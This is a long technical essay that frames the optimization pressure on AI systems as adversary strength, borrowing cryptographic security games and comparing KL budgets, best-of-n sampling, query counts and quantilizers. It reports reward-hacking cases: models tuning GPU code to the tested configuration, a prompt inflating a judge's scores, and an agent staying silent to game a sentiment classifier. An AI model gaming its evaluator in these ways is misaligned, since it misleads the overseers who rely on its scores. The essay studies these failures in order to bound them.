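# Optimization pressure as adversary strength: KL budgets, best-of-n sampling and query counts

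## How security definitions measure an adversary, and why the question arises for optimizing agents

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects or trains an AI system's outputs for a high score from an evaluator. The evaluator may be a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an answer), a test suite, a second language model that acts as judge, or a formal verifier. Evaluators make mistakes, and a system under enough pressure tends to find the ones that raise its score, which researchers call reward hacking. Cryptographers have a related problem when they specify how strong an attacker a cipher can withstand. They define that strength as a budget of computing time and queries to the system. For an AI agent that searches for high scores, three quantities could serve as the budget: the KL divergence of its behavior from a starting point, the number of samples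 it draws, and the number of times it queries the evaluator.

For example, suppose a language model writes answers to programming tasks and a test suite marks them. The suite's only flaw is that it gives full marks to a worthless answer whenever twenty yes/no features of the answer, such as whether it defines a helper function or sorts its input first, all match a particular pattern. In the model's ordinary output, each feature matches with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the flaw turns up with probability 2^-20, or about once in a million answers.

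The base policy is the model's distribution over outputs before anyone optimizes it against the suite, and the optimized policy is the distribution after training or selection. The suite's score is a proxy score because it stands in for the true quality of the answer. The failure event is the set of outputs that exploit the flaw, and its probability under the base policy is the base failure probability, p = 2^-20.

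An auditor who reads a thousand ordinary answers has less than one chance in a thousand of encountering the flaw, while the optimized policy may trigger it all the time. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that this can happen even if the optimizer has no representation of the evaluator's weakness, since keeping high-scoring outputs and dropping the rest can be enough to concentrate probability on the error. He cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for the stated reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at finding defects had not changed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, makes the general point that strong enough optimization turns small imperfections in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

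Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, observed this in a controlled experiment. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote programs for graphics processors in a simple loop. In each round the model proposed a revision, the harness timed it on a few known configurations, and the loop kept the revision only if its score went up. Gallego then tested the final program on a configuration that the search had never measured. No one had told the models to game the test. Of the 53 programs that beat the starting program by at least 5% on the known configurations, 16 failed to carry the gain over to the new one. Two of the 16 failed because of hardware limits, but most of the others contained code tuned to the test. Opus 4.7, for instance, wrote a fast path for the one parameter value that the harness measured. Its program scored 8.14 times as high as the starting program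 on that value, but only 0.90 times as high on the held-out configuration.

The 30% figure is rough, since Gallego used one chip and ran one search per combination of task and model. The length of the searches matters more here. They ran for ten to fifteen rounds, far fewer than the million answers that the twenty-feature example seems to require. The models had a task description and detailed feedback, so they did not have to rely on luck. Search effort therefore has no obvious unit, and security definitions are a sensible place to look for one.

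### A security game, step by step

A security game is a probability experiment that gives the word "secure" an exact meaning by fixing what an attacker may do and what counts as success. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, describes the usual parts. An honest party, the challenger, sets up the system and typically draws secret keys at random. The adversary queries an oracle, a black box that answers questions of a permitted kind. The adversary then attempts a task that ought to be infeasible, and a stated condition decides whether it has won.

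In their basic example, the adversary picks two messages. The challenger generates keys, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and gives the adversary the ciphertext. The adversary wins if it identifies which message was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the adversary's advantage is the amount by which its winning rate exceeds one half. Other games ask the adversary to bring about a forbidden state, such as a fraudulent election result that passes verification. Keeler and Smyth call these reachability games. An evaluator's flaw fits this second pattern, with the failure event as the forbidden state.

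The twenty-feature example makes a small reachability game:

1. Setup: the challenger picks at random which of the 2^20 patterns of features triggers the flaw, and keeps the choice secret.
2. Queries: the adversary submits up to q candidate answers, and for each it learns only whether the answer triggered the flaw.
3. Winning condition: the adversary submits a final answer and wins if that answer lies in the failure event.

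An adversary that makes no queries wins with probability 2^-20, which is the baseline. With q queries, it can test q different patterns and, if none of them works, guess a new one at the end. Its chance of winning is then (q + 1)/2^20, and its advantage is q/2^20. No strategy does better, because each "no" rules out only the pattern tested. A thousand queries give an advantage of about 0.001.

The setup has to draw the flaw at random because a security claim must hold for every adversary within the limits, including one with the right pattern already written into its program. If the flaw were fixed in advance, that adversary would win at the first attempt and the bound would fail. Real evaluators have fixed flaws, and a language model may already contain some information about them. For example, Gallego reports a winning program with a special branch for a standard 256-bit hash width, which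 the model could have learned from public sources.

### Concrete security: time, queries and advantage

With a game in hand, one can state a security claim as a relation between resources and success. In words: no adversary with running time at most t and at most q queries wins with advantage above ε. In symbols:

Adv(t, q) ≤ ε,

where Adv(t, q) is the largest advantage that any adversary within those limits achieves. This style goes by the name of concrete security. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, applied it to standard ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, and they credit the approach to earlier work by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway. Most theorists before them had asked only whether an attack runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. That question separates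 feasible attacks from infeasible ones in the limit, but it gives an engineer no number for a particular key.

In the full version of the paper, issued under the same title, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) explain why they count queries separately from running time. Earlier authors had not done so, because an adversary cannot make more queries than its running time allows. Bellare and colleagues object that the two resources are very different in practice, since local computation is comparatively easy to obtain, whereas each query needs the cooperation of whoever holds the key. Their advantage function therefore takes running time, the number of encryption queries and the amount of ciphertext these return as separate arguments, and for stronger attacks it adds the same two counts for decryption. Running time also includes the size of the adversary's program, so a huge table of prepared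 answers counts toward it.

One of their results shows how a query count alone can measure an adversary's strength. In a variant of counter mode, the sender picks a random starting point for each message, and security can fail if two messages use overlapping ranges of counter values. The bound on the adversary's advantage has two terms. The first reflects possible weakness in the underlying cipher. The second is μ(q − 1)/(L·2^l), where q is the number of queries, μ is the amount of data in bits, L is the cipher's output length and l is its input length. The second term remains even if the cipher is ideal, and it does not depend on running time. For one-block messages and l = 64, it is roughly q²/2^64. With 2^20 queries (about a million), this is about 1 in 17 million. With 2^32 queries (about four billion), it reaches about 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any security.

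*Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) distinguishes two settings, which correspond to the two parts of that bound. In the information-theoretic setting, a query-bounded adversary can make a limited number of oracle queries but can use unlimited computation. Its winning probability has an upper bound that depends only on the number of queries. The twenty-feature game above is in this setting. In the computational setting, the adversary's computing power is also limited, which makes it compute-bounded.

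In the computational setting, the security guarantee depends on the hardness of some problem that experts believe to be hard, such as one in number theory. The proof takes any adversary A against the system and uses it to build a solver B for that problem. In the best case, A's winning probability exceeds B's by only a small amount, and B runs only slightly longer than A, so a good attack on the system would yield a good algorithm for the problem.

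Suppose the operator of the test suite also publishes a cryptographic hash of the secret pattern, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. An adversary can now hash all 2^20 patterns, compare the results with the published one, and win without querying the evaluator, so a limit on queries gives no protection. The only remaining obstacle is the computation required, and a million hashes take very little. A real guarantee would need a far longer pattern and the assumption that nobody can reverse the hash quickly.

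### A security game for AI systems

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies this machinery to language models and agents. The game begins with several rounds of training. Flags specify whether the adversary may tamper with the training data in a given round, see the resulting model, query it as a black box, or supply context at the time of use. The adversary then chooses a prompt and, if its flags allow, a context, and the system produces a result. A yes-or-no predicate φ tests whether the prompt, context and result together meet the system's goals of being helpful and harmless. The adversary wins if φ fails. A second predicate rules out trivial wins, such as training a model to assert that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

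The baseline comes from a companion game without an attacker. A system is c-complete (the authors' own letter is p) if an efficient algorithm that picks prompts without seeing the model still gets an acceptable result with probability at least c. Villa and colleagues then define

Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − c).

If a system gives acceptable results 99% of the time and an adversary makes it fail 5% of the time, the advantage is 0.04. The system is secure at level ε if no probabilistic polynomial-time adversary has an advantage greater than ε. 1 − c resembles a base failure probability, since both describe how often the system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. The resemblance is loose because completeness must hold for every efficient way of choosing prompts, whereas a base policy is a single distribution.

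The definition only loosely limits the strength of an adversary's search. Its flags specify which kinds of access the adversary has, and the polynomial-time requirement rules out absurdly long computations, but no parameter counts the adversary's calls to the model. The same definition covers an attacker with ten calls and one with ten million. Bellare and colleagues had set out to remove this coarseness from the theory of encryption.

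The roles also differ, since the AI system is the target in this game, while in the twenty-feature example it does the searching and the evaluator is the target. Villa and colleagues use "security" for harm by malicious actors "other than the model itself" and "safety" for harm that stems from the model's own shortcomings. Under their definitions, an agent that games its evaluator without malice would be a safety problem, but one can ask for a bound on its success in either case.

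### Resources spent and properties of the result

KL divergence, sample count and query count are the three candidate measures to compare with t and q. KL divergence measures how far the agent's behavior has moved from the base policy. It is the log ratio of optimized to base probability, averaged over the optimized policy's outputs. The sample count is n in best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The query count is the number of candidates on which the searcher gets feedback from the evaluator.

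Samples and queries are resources that the searcher uses. An operator can count them as they occur and stop the searcher at a limit, as in a security game. KL divergence measures how far the result of the search is from the base policy. Two searchers with the same number of samples can end at very different distances, because one may ignore the scores and return its first draw. A searcher that already knows the flaw can move far from the base policy with a single sample.

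Researchers have not always kept this distinction. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton described KL as a resource to be spent, and others adopted the phrase. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers who train models on human feedback still track the KL "spent" during a run, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug. But the 2022 paper also found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimization, and concluded that KL is an inadequate metric for how much optimization has occurred.

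Wahi's framework separates each optimization method's budget from KL divergence, which measures behavior. The budget may consist of samples, training resources, context length or permitted edits to a prompt. A cap on edits does not cap KL, since one added line can transform a model's behavior and a long addition may barely change it.

He also shows that a class of policies can reach farther from the base policy in KL distance and still have a smaller maximum overestimate. Suppose the base policy produces three worthless outputs equally often, and the evaluator wrongly gives the second one a point. One class contains the base policy and a policy that moves most of its probability to the first output, at a KL distance of 0.280. The largest overestimate in this class is 1/3, which is the base policy's own error, because the other policy produces the second output less often. Another class contains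 the base policy and a policy that shifts a little probability to the second output, at a distance of only 0.013. The largest overestimate here is 0.4, because the shift is toward the output that the evaluator misjudges.

Another objection to KL is practical. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that KL must be estimated from a finite sample of text, which is hard in so many dimensions, and that an optimizer under a KL penalty may exploit errors in the estimate. It also reports large differences in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect.

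The case for KL is that harm depends on what an agent finally does, and a KL limit constrains that behavior however the agent arrived at it. Wahi's bound on an evaluator's extra error applies equally to training, selection and prompt revision, provided that someone actually controls the divergence. A limit on the number of samples doesn't give the same protection against an agent that does more than sample.

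### Existing threat levels

Some papers already set an adversary's budget in units of this kind, but for related problems. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway between AI agents and a database, where the owner caps how much the accepted queries may reveal. Its "optimizing adversary" searches for a hidden sales figure by repeated halving, which takes 11 accepted queries that each use two units of the budget. The owner's standard budget of 12 units stops the search after six queries, and a tighter budget of 8 units stops it after four. Only a looser budget of 24 units lets the adversary recover the figure. This adversary is query-bounded with a declared limit, but it targets a secret in a database rather than a flaw in a scoring rule.

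*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on robust reinforcement learning, sets a KL budget for an adversary. The adversary changes the dynamics of the agent's environment, and its altered model must stay within a KL divergence B of the nominal one. The budget limits how hostile the adversary can make the environment, but not how hard an agent may search for a high score.

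Gallego comes closest to defining a threat level for evaluators. He proves a limit on how far a searcher can inflate its measured score, given the total information capacity of the feedback it has received. The limit holds for every searcher, "independently of its strategy or intentions". This has the form of a concrete-security claim, with bits of feedback in place of queries. However, the limit covers score inflation on a finite pool of test cases and would not reveal a flaw that the evaluator shows on every case. None of these papers specifies how many samples, queries or units of KL an evaluator must withstand before anyone relies on it, and they offer no evidence on whether laboratories' safety frameworks or technical standards do.

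## What a KL budget permits

A KL budget caps the average log ratio of optimized to base probability, and how much protection that gives depends on the exact definition. If π is the optimized policy and π₀ the base policy, then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when the policies are identical, and it is infinite if the optimized policy sometimes produces an output that the base policy never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret the quantity as evidence. An observer who watches the optimized policy act, without knowing which of the two policies it is, gains this much evidence on average for the right answer.

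By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total divergence over a sequence of actions equals the expected sum of the divergences at the individual steps. In the twenty-feature example, suppose the model chooses the features one at a time, and the optimized policy always picks the matching option while the base policy picks each of the two options with probability 1/2. Each choice then contributes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and all twenty contribute 13.86 nats, which is ln(2^20).

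This matters for agents because their tasks are long. A policy that differs from the base policy by 0.01 nats per step is 100 nats away after 10,000 steps. The per-step average can also be small when the change in behavior is large. If an answer has 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) and the optimized policy makes the twenty features appear somewhere in it, the average is 0.0014 nats per token, even though the flaw now appears every time.

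### Penalties and budgets in training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward, and for a language model the reward is usually the proxy score. Developers often subtract a penalty for distance from the base policy, so that training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the proxy score and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation. At each token, the software takes the log-probability under the current policy, subtracts the log-probability under the base policy and multiplies the difference by β. These penalties accumulate over the tokens, while the reward model's score normally arrives at the end of the answer.

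Unlike a KL budget, a KL penalty with a fixed weight β doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the base policy, because a large enough reward r can outweigh the penalty. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose that every ordinary answer scores 0 and an answer that triggers the flaw scores 1. With β = 0.1, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 22,000, the failure probability reaches 2%, and the policy ends up 0.18 nats from the base policy. With β halved to 0.05, the factor is 485 million, failure is almost certain, and the distance is 13.8 nats, about 75 times as large.

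Developers can enforce a budget by adjusting β during training so that the measured KL stays near a target. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it stopped making a difference once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They then designed a policy network that takes a KL budget as an input and cannot exceed it.

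### The worst case

Suppose a developer does enforce a budget of κ nats. The data-processing inequality gives a limit on how often the failure event can then occur. It states that merging outcomes into coarser categories can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. One can therefore merge all outputs into two categories, failure and no failure. Let p be the base failure probability, and let q now stand for the failure probability of the optimized policy rather than for a number of queries. Then

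q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ κ.

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, and it grows as q rises above p. The largest q that satisfies the inequality is the worst case. For the twenty-feature example, with p = 2^-20, it takes these values:

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
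| 13.9 or more | 100% |

A budget of 1 nat can raise the probability of a failure from one in a million to about one in ten. A searcher who knew nothing about the flaw and tested patterns one by one would need about 99,000 queries to have the same chance of triggering the failure. Keeping the probability below ten in a million would require a budget of about 0.000014 nats.

These limits are high because they depend on p only through its logarithm. When p is small, the worst-case failure rate is roughly κ/ln(1/p), or somewhat more. If the flaw required forty features instead of twenty, its base probability would fall to about one in a trillion, but a budget of 1 nat would allow a failure rate of 4.2%. The 100 nats from the 10,000-step task would allow a rate of 73% for a flaw that required two hundred features, which the base policy would in practice never produce.

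These numbers cannot be lowered, because for every budget some policy reaches the limit. With probability q, this policy draws an output from the base policy's failures, and otherwise from its ordinary outputs. It preserves the base policy's proportions within each category, so the ratio of new to old probability is the same for every output in that category. The two-outcome formula therefore gives the KL divergence exactly. At 1 nat, about nine outputs in ten are ordinary and indistinguishable from the base policy's, and the rest exploit the flaw. The failures contribute 1.09 nats to the divergence and the ordinary outputs contribute −0.09.

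Like a security guarantee, the bound covers every policy within the budget, regardless of the method or computing power used to produce it. It is weak unless the budget is tiny or the failure is extremely rare under the base policy. The bound also concerns which policies exist, and no feasible search may be able to find some of those within the budget.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The worst-case bound concerns how often a failure occurs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead studied how far the average proxy score can rise under a KL limit without any improvement in true quality. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the evaluator's error. The answer depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X, which describe how quickly extreme values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, the probability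 of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average, however high, and any KL budget, however small, there is a policy within the budget whose average score exceeds the target. The proof uses the mixture policy described above, with "the score exceeds t" in place of the failure event. Suppose, for example, that scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs raises the average by about 15 and has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that scores above a million in one output out of 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. As t grows, a smaller share of these outputs is enough to raise the average by the same amount, which lowers the divergence. The outputs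 also become rarer under the base policy, which raises the divergence, but under heavy tails this effect is smaller.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of scores to language models, where each action appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, some policies very close to the base policy have enormous proxy scores but are on average no better than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

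With light tails, a finite budget allows only a finite rise in the average, and the rise shrinks to zero with the budget. If the error is also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the average true quality of the optimal policy grow without bound. Independence is a strong assumption. The paper describes a case in which the evaluator errs only on answers of middling quality, with errors that average zero. The highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large errors, so selecting for high scores does not produce excellent answers.

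To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, which implies light tails. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random text.

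Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The highest-rated one was so unlikely under the Llama model that a policy using it in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, yet its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. At about the same KL divergence, the optimized policy in the twenty-feature example can trigger the flaw nearly every time. A KL limit is therefore much stricter on gibberish that a base policy would never write than on exploits that take the form of ordinary answers.

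These measurements are reassuring about the average score of two fairly small reward models, but they provide little evidence about rare flaws. A sample of 16,000 texts would have only about a 1.5% chance of containing a one-in-a-million failure. The authors also caution that they measured the tails of the reward, not those of the error itself, and that future reward models may have heavier tails. They note that optimizing against small reward models reduced true quality in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, even though the reward models they measured look light-tailed. They attribute this to errors and quality not being independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why current training with human feedback succeeds.

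If an evaluator has a maximum score, catastrophic Goodhart is impossible, because the average score can't exceed that maximum. The worst-case failure probability stays the same, though. The test suite in the twenty-feature example has a maximum score, and a KL budget of 1 nat still allows the flaw to appear in 9.5% of answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence, a stricter measure than KL, prevents the score from inflating without bound for a broad class of tails.

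### When the base policy only imitates a trusted one

So far the base policy has been the standard of acceptable behavior. In practice, it is usually a model trained to imitate people the developer trusts. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can have a small KL divergence from the imitator but a large one from the people. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator, trained on limited data, gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person. Imitation training doesn't prevent this, because it reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, from the person to the imitator.

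Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that predicts by Bayesian reasoning over all computer programs and gives shorter programs more initial weight. Any program that predicts a person's actions well can be modified to make identical predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on act to maximize the reward. No past data can distinguish the two versions, so the imitator must keep giving weight to the modified one. If the modification takes 20 extra bits of code, its weight relative to the original is at least 2^-20, the same as the base failure probability in the twenty-feature example. An agent can therefore switch to the modified behavior with a total KL divergence of about 13.9 nats, however long it continues.

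The number of extra bits depends on the complexity of the reward function and of the unprecedented event, and on the level of reward the agent aims for. Training data affects the bound only indirectly, because with more data some simple events are no longer unprecedented. But Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data increases, the complexity of the simplest event that is still unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A developer therefore cannot rely on more data to make a larger KL budget safe.

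One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as both the base policy and a simulated student. An agent played the student's teacher and was rewarded according to how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used a large part of its budget in the first few turns. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little additional KL. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently.

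GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the KL per token was lower. The paper recommends that developers think in terms of total KL rather than KL per token.

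The authors also compare the budget with how real teachers behave. Making an event of base probability p certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p), so 10 nats are enough to guarantee any event with a base probability of at least 1 in 22,026. The authors consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats from the people the imitator imitates.

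The experiment was small, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller one, of which one was discarded because the agent had learned too little. Silence is also a mild failure. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing behavior having a short description, and the paper acknowledges that silence is simple for a different reason. The experiment still supports the claim that an agent can use some of its KL budget to move a language model into a simple pattern and then stay there while using little more.

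The proposed remedy replaces the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. The method ensures with high probability that the set contains the correct model of the trusted person. When it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within κ nats of the pessimistic imitator is then also within κ nats of the person, so an agent with a finite budget cannot take an action that the person would never take.

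With this protection, the agent sometimes stops and waits for a human, and in an extreme case the models could disagree so much that it never acts. Earlier work by Cohen and others shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime, so requests eventually become rare. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large language model, and the authors expect that staying close to human behavior would limit an agent's potential for superhuman performance. The worst-case bound also still applies. If the trusted person triggers a failure once in a million answers, a policy within 1 nat of that person may still trigger it in 9.5% of answers.

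### Evidence on KL penalties in practice

One reason to limit KL is that a developer can estimate it during training from log-probabilities that the software already computes, without knowing the evaluator's flaws, although the estimates have errors. KL also has an advantage over some simpler distances, such as total variation distance, which Cohen and colleagues consider. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved and ignores how unlikely the outputs were to begin with. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL budget at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

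Some experiments show a large benefit from KL regularization. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a language model against a small reward model and measured true quality with a larger one. The base policy scored 16.37. Training lowered this to 9.16 without regularization and raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty. In a traffic simulation with a flawed reward, the unregularized policy was about 25 times as bad as the base policy by the true measure, while the policy with a KL penalty was better than the base policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, policies trained with KL regularization performed much better than those trained without it. In the same paper's experiments, regularization was unnecessary with a reward model retrained to give cautious scores.

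Laidlaw and colleagues report results for whichever penalty weight they tried gave the highest true reward. A developer who has only the proxy score can't choose the weight this way, and the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty does more than stop training before it goes too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty had the same effect as ending the run early, because a policy's true quality depended only on the KL distance it had reached, whatever the penalty weight. For a given true quality, the runs with a penalty also had a larger gap between proxy score and true score, and the paper's other experiments used no penalty.

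In the more recent *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit from a KL penalty. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 against a judge that gives scores without reasoning first, then checked the results with a stronger judge. The policies showed similar reward hacking with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. This is evidence against relying on a standard KL penalty, but weaker evidence against a KL budget, because a fixed penalty weight does not determine the KL distance at which training ends.

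Both results are compatible with those of Laidlaw and colleagues if a penalty helps mainly by keeping the policy where the evaluator is still reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a limitation of the KL penalty, which controls how far a policy moves but treats all directions alike, including those in which the reward model is accurate. In a sweep of penalty weights on a one-billion-parameter model, heavier penalties kept the policy closer to the base policy but left it less room to improve. The paper's proposed method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, achieved the highest true reward at a moderate KL distance.

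Other researchers consider KL the wrong measure of distance. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting to a reward model learned from a fixed set of human preferences. They propose chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. The two measures differ greatly for rare failures. The mixture policy that triggers the twenty-feature flaw in 9.5% of answers has a KL divergence of 1 nat and a chi-squared divergence of about 9,400. In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, chi-squared regularization reached a true score of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL, but that gap is smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

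A developer can also inadvertently loosen a KL limit by changing the base policy. Some training recipes periodically reset the base policy to a recent version of the model, so the penalty measures distance from that version. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that k rounds with such resets should lead to the same optimum as a single run with the penalty weight divided by k. The proxy scores in its experiments fit this prediction. However, true quality was significantly higher with the resets than in a single run, so it depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

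### The optimum and the worst case

Unlike the worst-case policy, which favors the flaw over everything else, the optimum of the penalized objective multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same score by the same factor. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the share of exploits among the accepted answers to each prompt therefore stays exactly what it was under the base policy. If the base policy earns full marks honestly in 30% of its answers to the programming tasks, only about one full-mark answer in 315,000 exploits the flaw, and this holds at the optimum for every penalty weight. On this account, a rare flaw becomes dangerous only if honest full marks are also rare.

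Actual training need not reach that optimum. It adjusts parameters that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty. Li and colleagues studied the effect in a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer. The model solved 64 multiplication problems, and on each one the verifier also accepted one wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced the share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems penalized that answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16.0% but varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points. A flaw that works on every task can therefore spread well beyond its original share, which the optimum would have left unchanged.

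A KL penalty keeps a policy close to the base policy, including its faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that if the base policy sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. Making them less likely than they are under that policy means accepting a lower value of the objective.

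KL may be a better guide to general drift than to rare failures. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that how much a model forgets its earlier skills depends on its KL divergence from the base policy, measured on the new task. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the relationship accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link across its own models and datasets, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Forgetting is a change in average performance, which is easier to detect than a failure in one answer out of a thousand.

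In long tasks, small changes in individual actions can also accumulate in the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that placed too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can stay close to the base policy in every decision and still drive glucose far outside the healthy range. In this simulation and in one of pandemic control, a KL penalty on individual actions prevented the collapse that occurred without regularization, but it did not improve on the base policy. Penalizing divergence in the states the policy reached, such as the patient's glucose level, worked much better in the insulin simulation. That requires a second neural network to estimate the divergence, because the log-probabilities of the actions no longer suffice.

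## Limits on the largest probability ratio: quantilizers and cryptographic proofs

A KL budget limits only the average log ratio, so the worst policy within 1 nat can make every output that triggers the twenty-feature flaw about 99,000 times as likely as before. A developer can prevent this by limiting the ratio for each output separately. Max divergence is the log of the largest ratio:

D∞(π‖π₀) = max ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

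where the maximum runs over all outputs y that the optimized policy can produce. For the policy just described, it is 11.5 nats. If the max divergence is at most D, no output can become more than e^D times as likely, and neither can any set of outputs. The failure probability is then at most p·e^D. Unlike the limit under a KL budget, this one shrinks in proportion to p.

### Sampling from the top fraction

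Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that imposes such a limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting agent, a quantilizer, as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximizes its score. It chooses an output in four steps:

1. Take a base policy, such as a model of how likely a person is to choose each action.
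2. Rank the outputs by proxy score.
3. Starting from the top, keep outputs until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction f. If the last one would overshoot, keep only part of its probability.
4. Draw one of the kept outputs at random, in proportion to the probabilities kept.

The total probability of the kept outputs goes from f to 1, so each becomes 1/f times as likely, except the last one, which may be scaled by a smaller factor. All other outputs get probability zero. The max divergence from the base policy is therefore at most ln(1/f), which is 2.3 nats for the top 10% and 4.6 nats for the top 1%. With f = 1 the quantilizer is the base policy, and as f approaches zero it approaches a pure maximizer.

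This gives a guarantee about harms that the developer cannot describe. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Since π(y) ≤ π₀(y)/f for every output,

E_π[c] = Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/f)·c(y) = E_π₀[c]/f.

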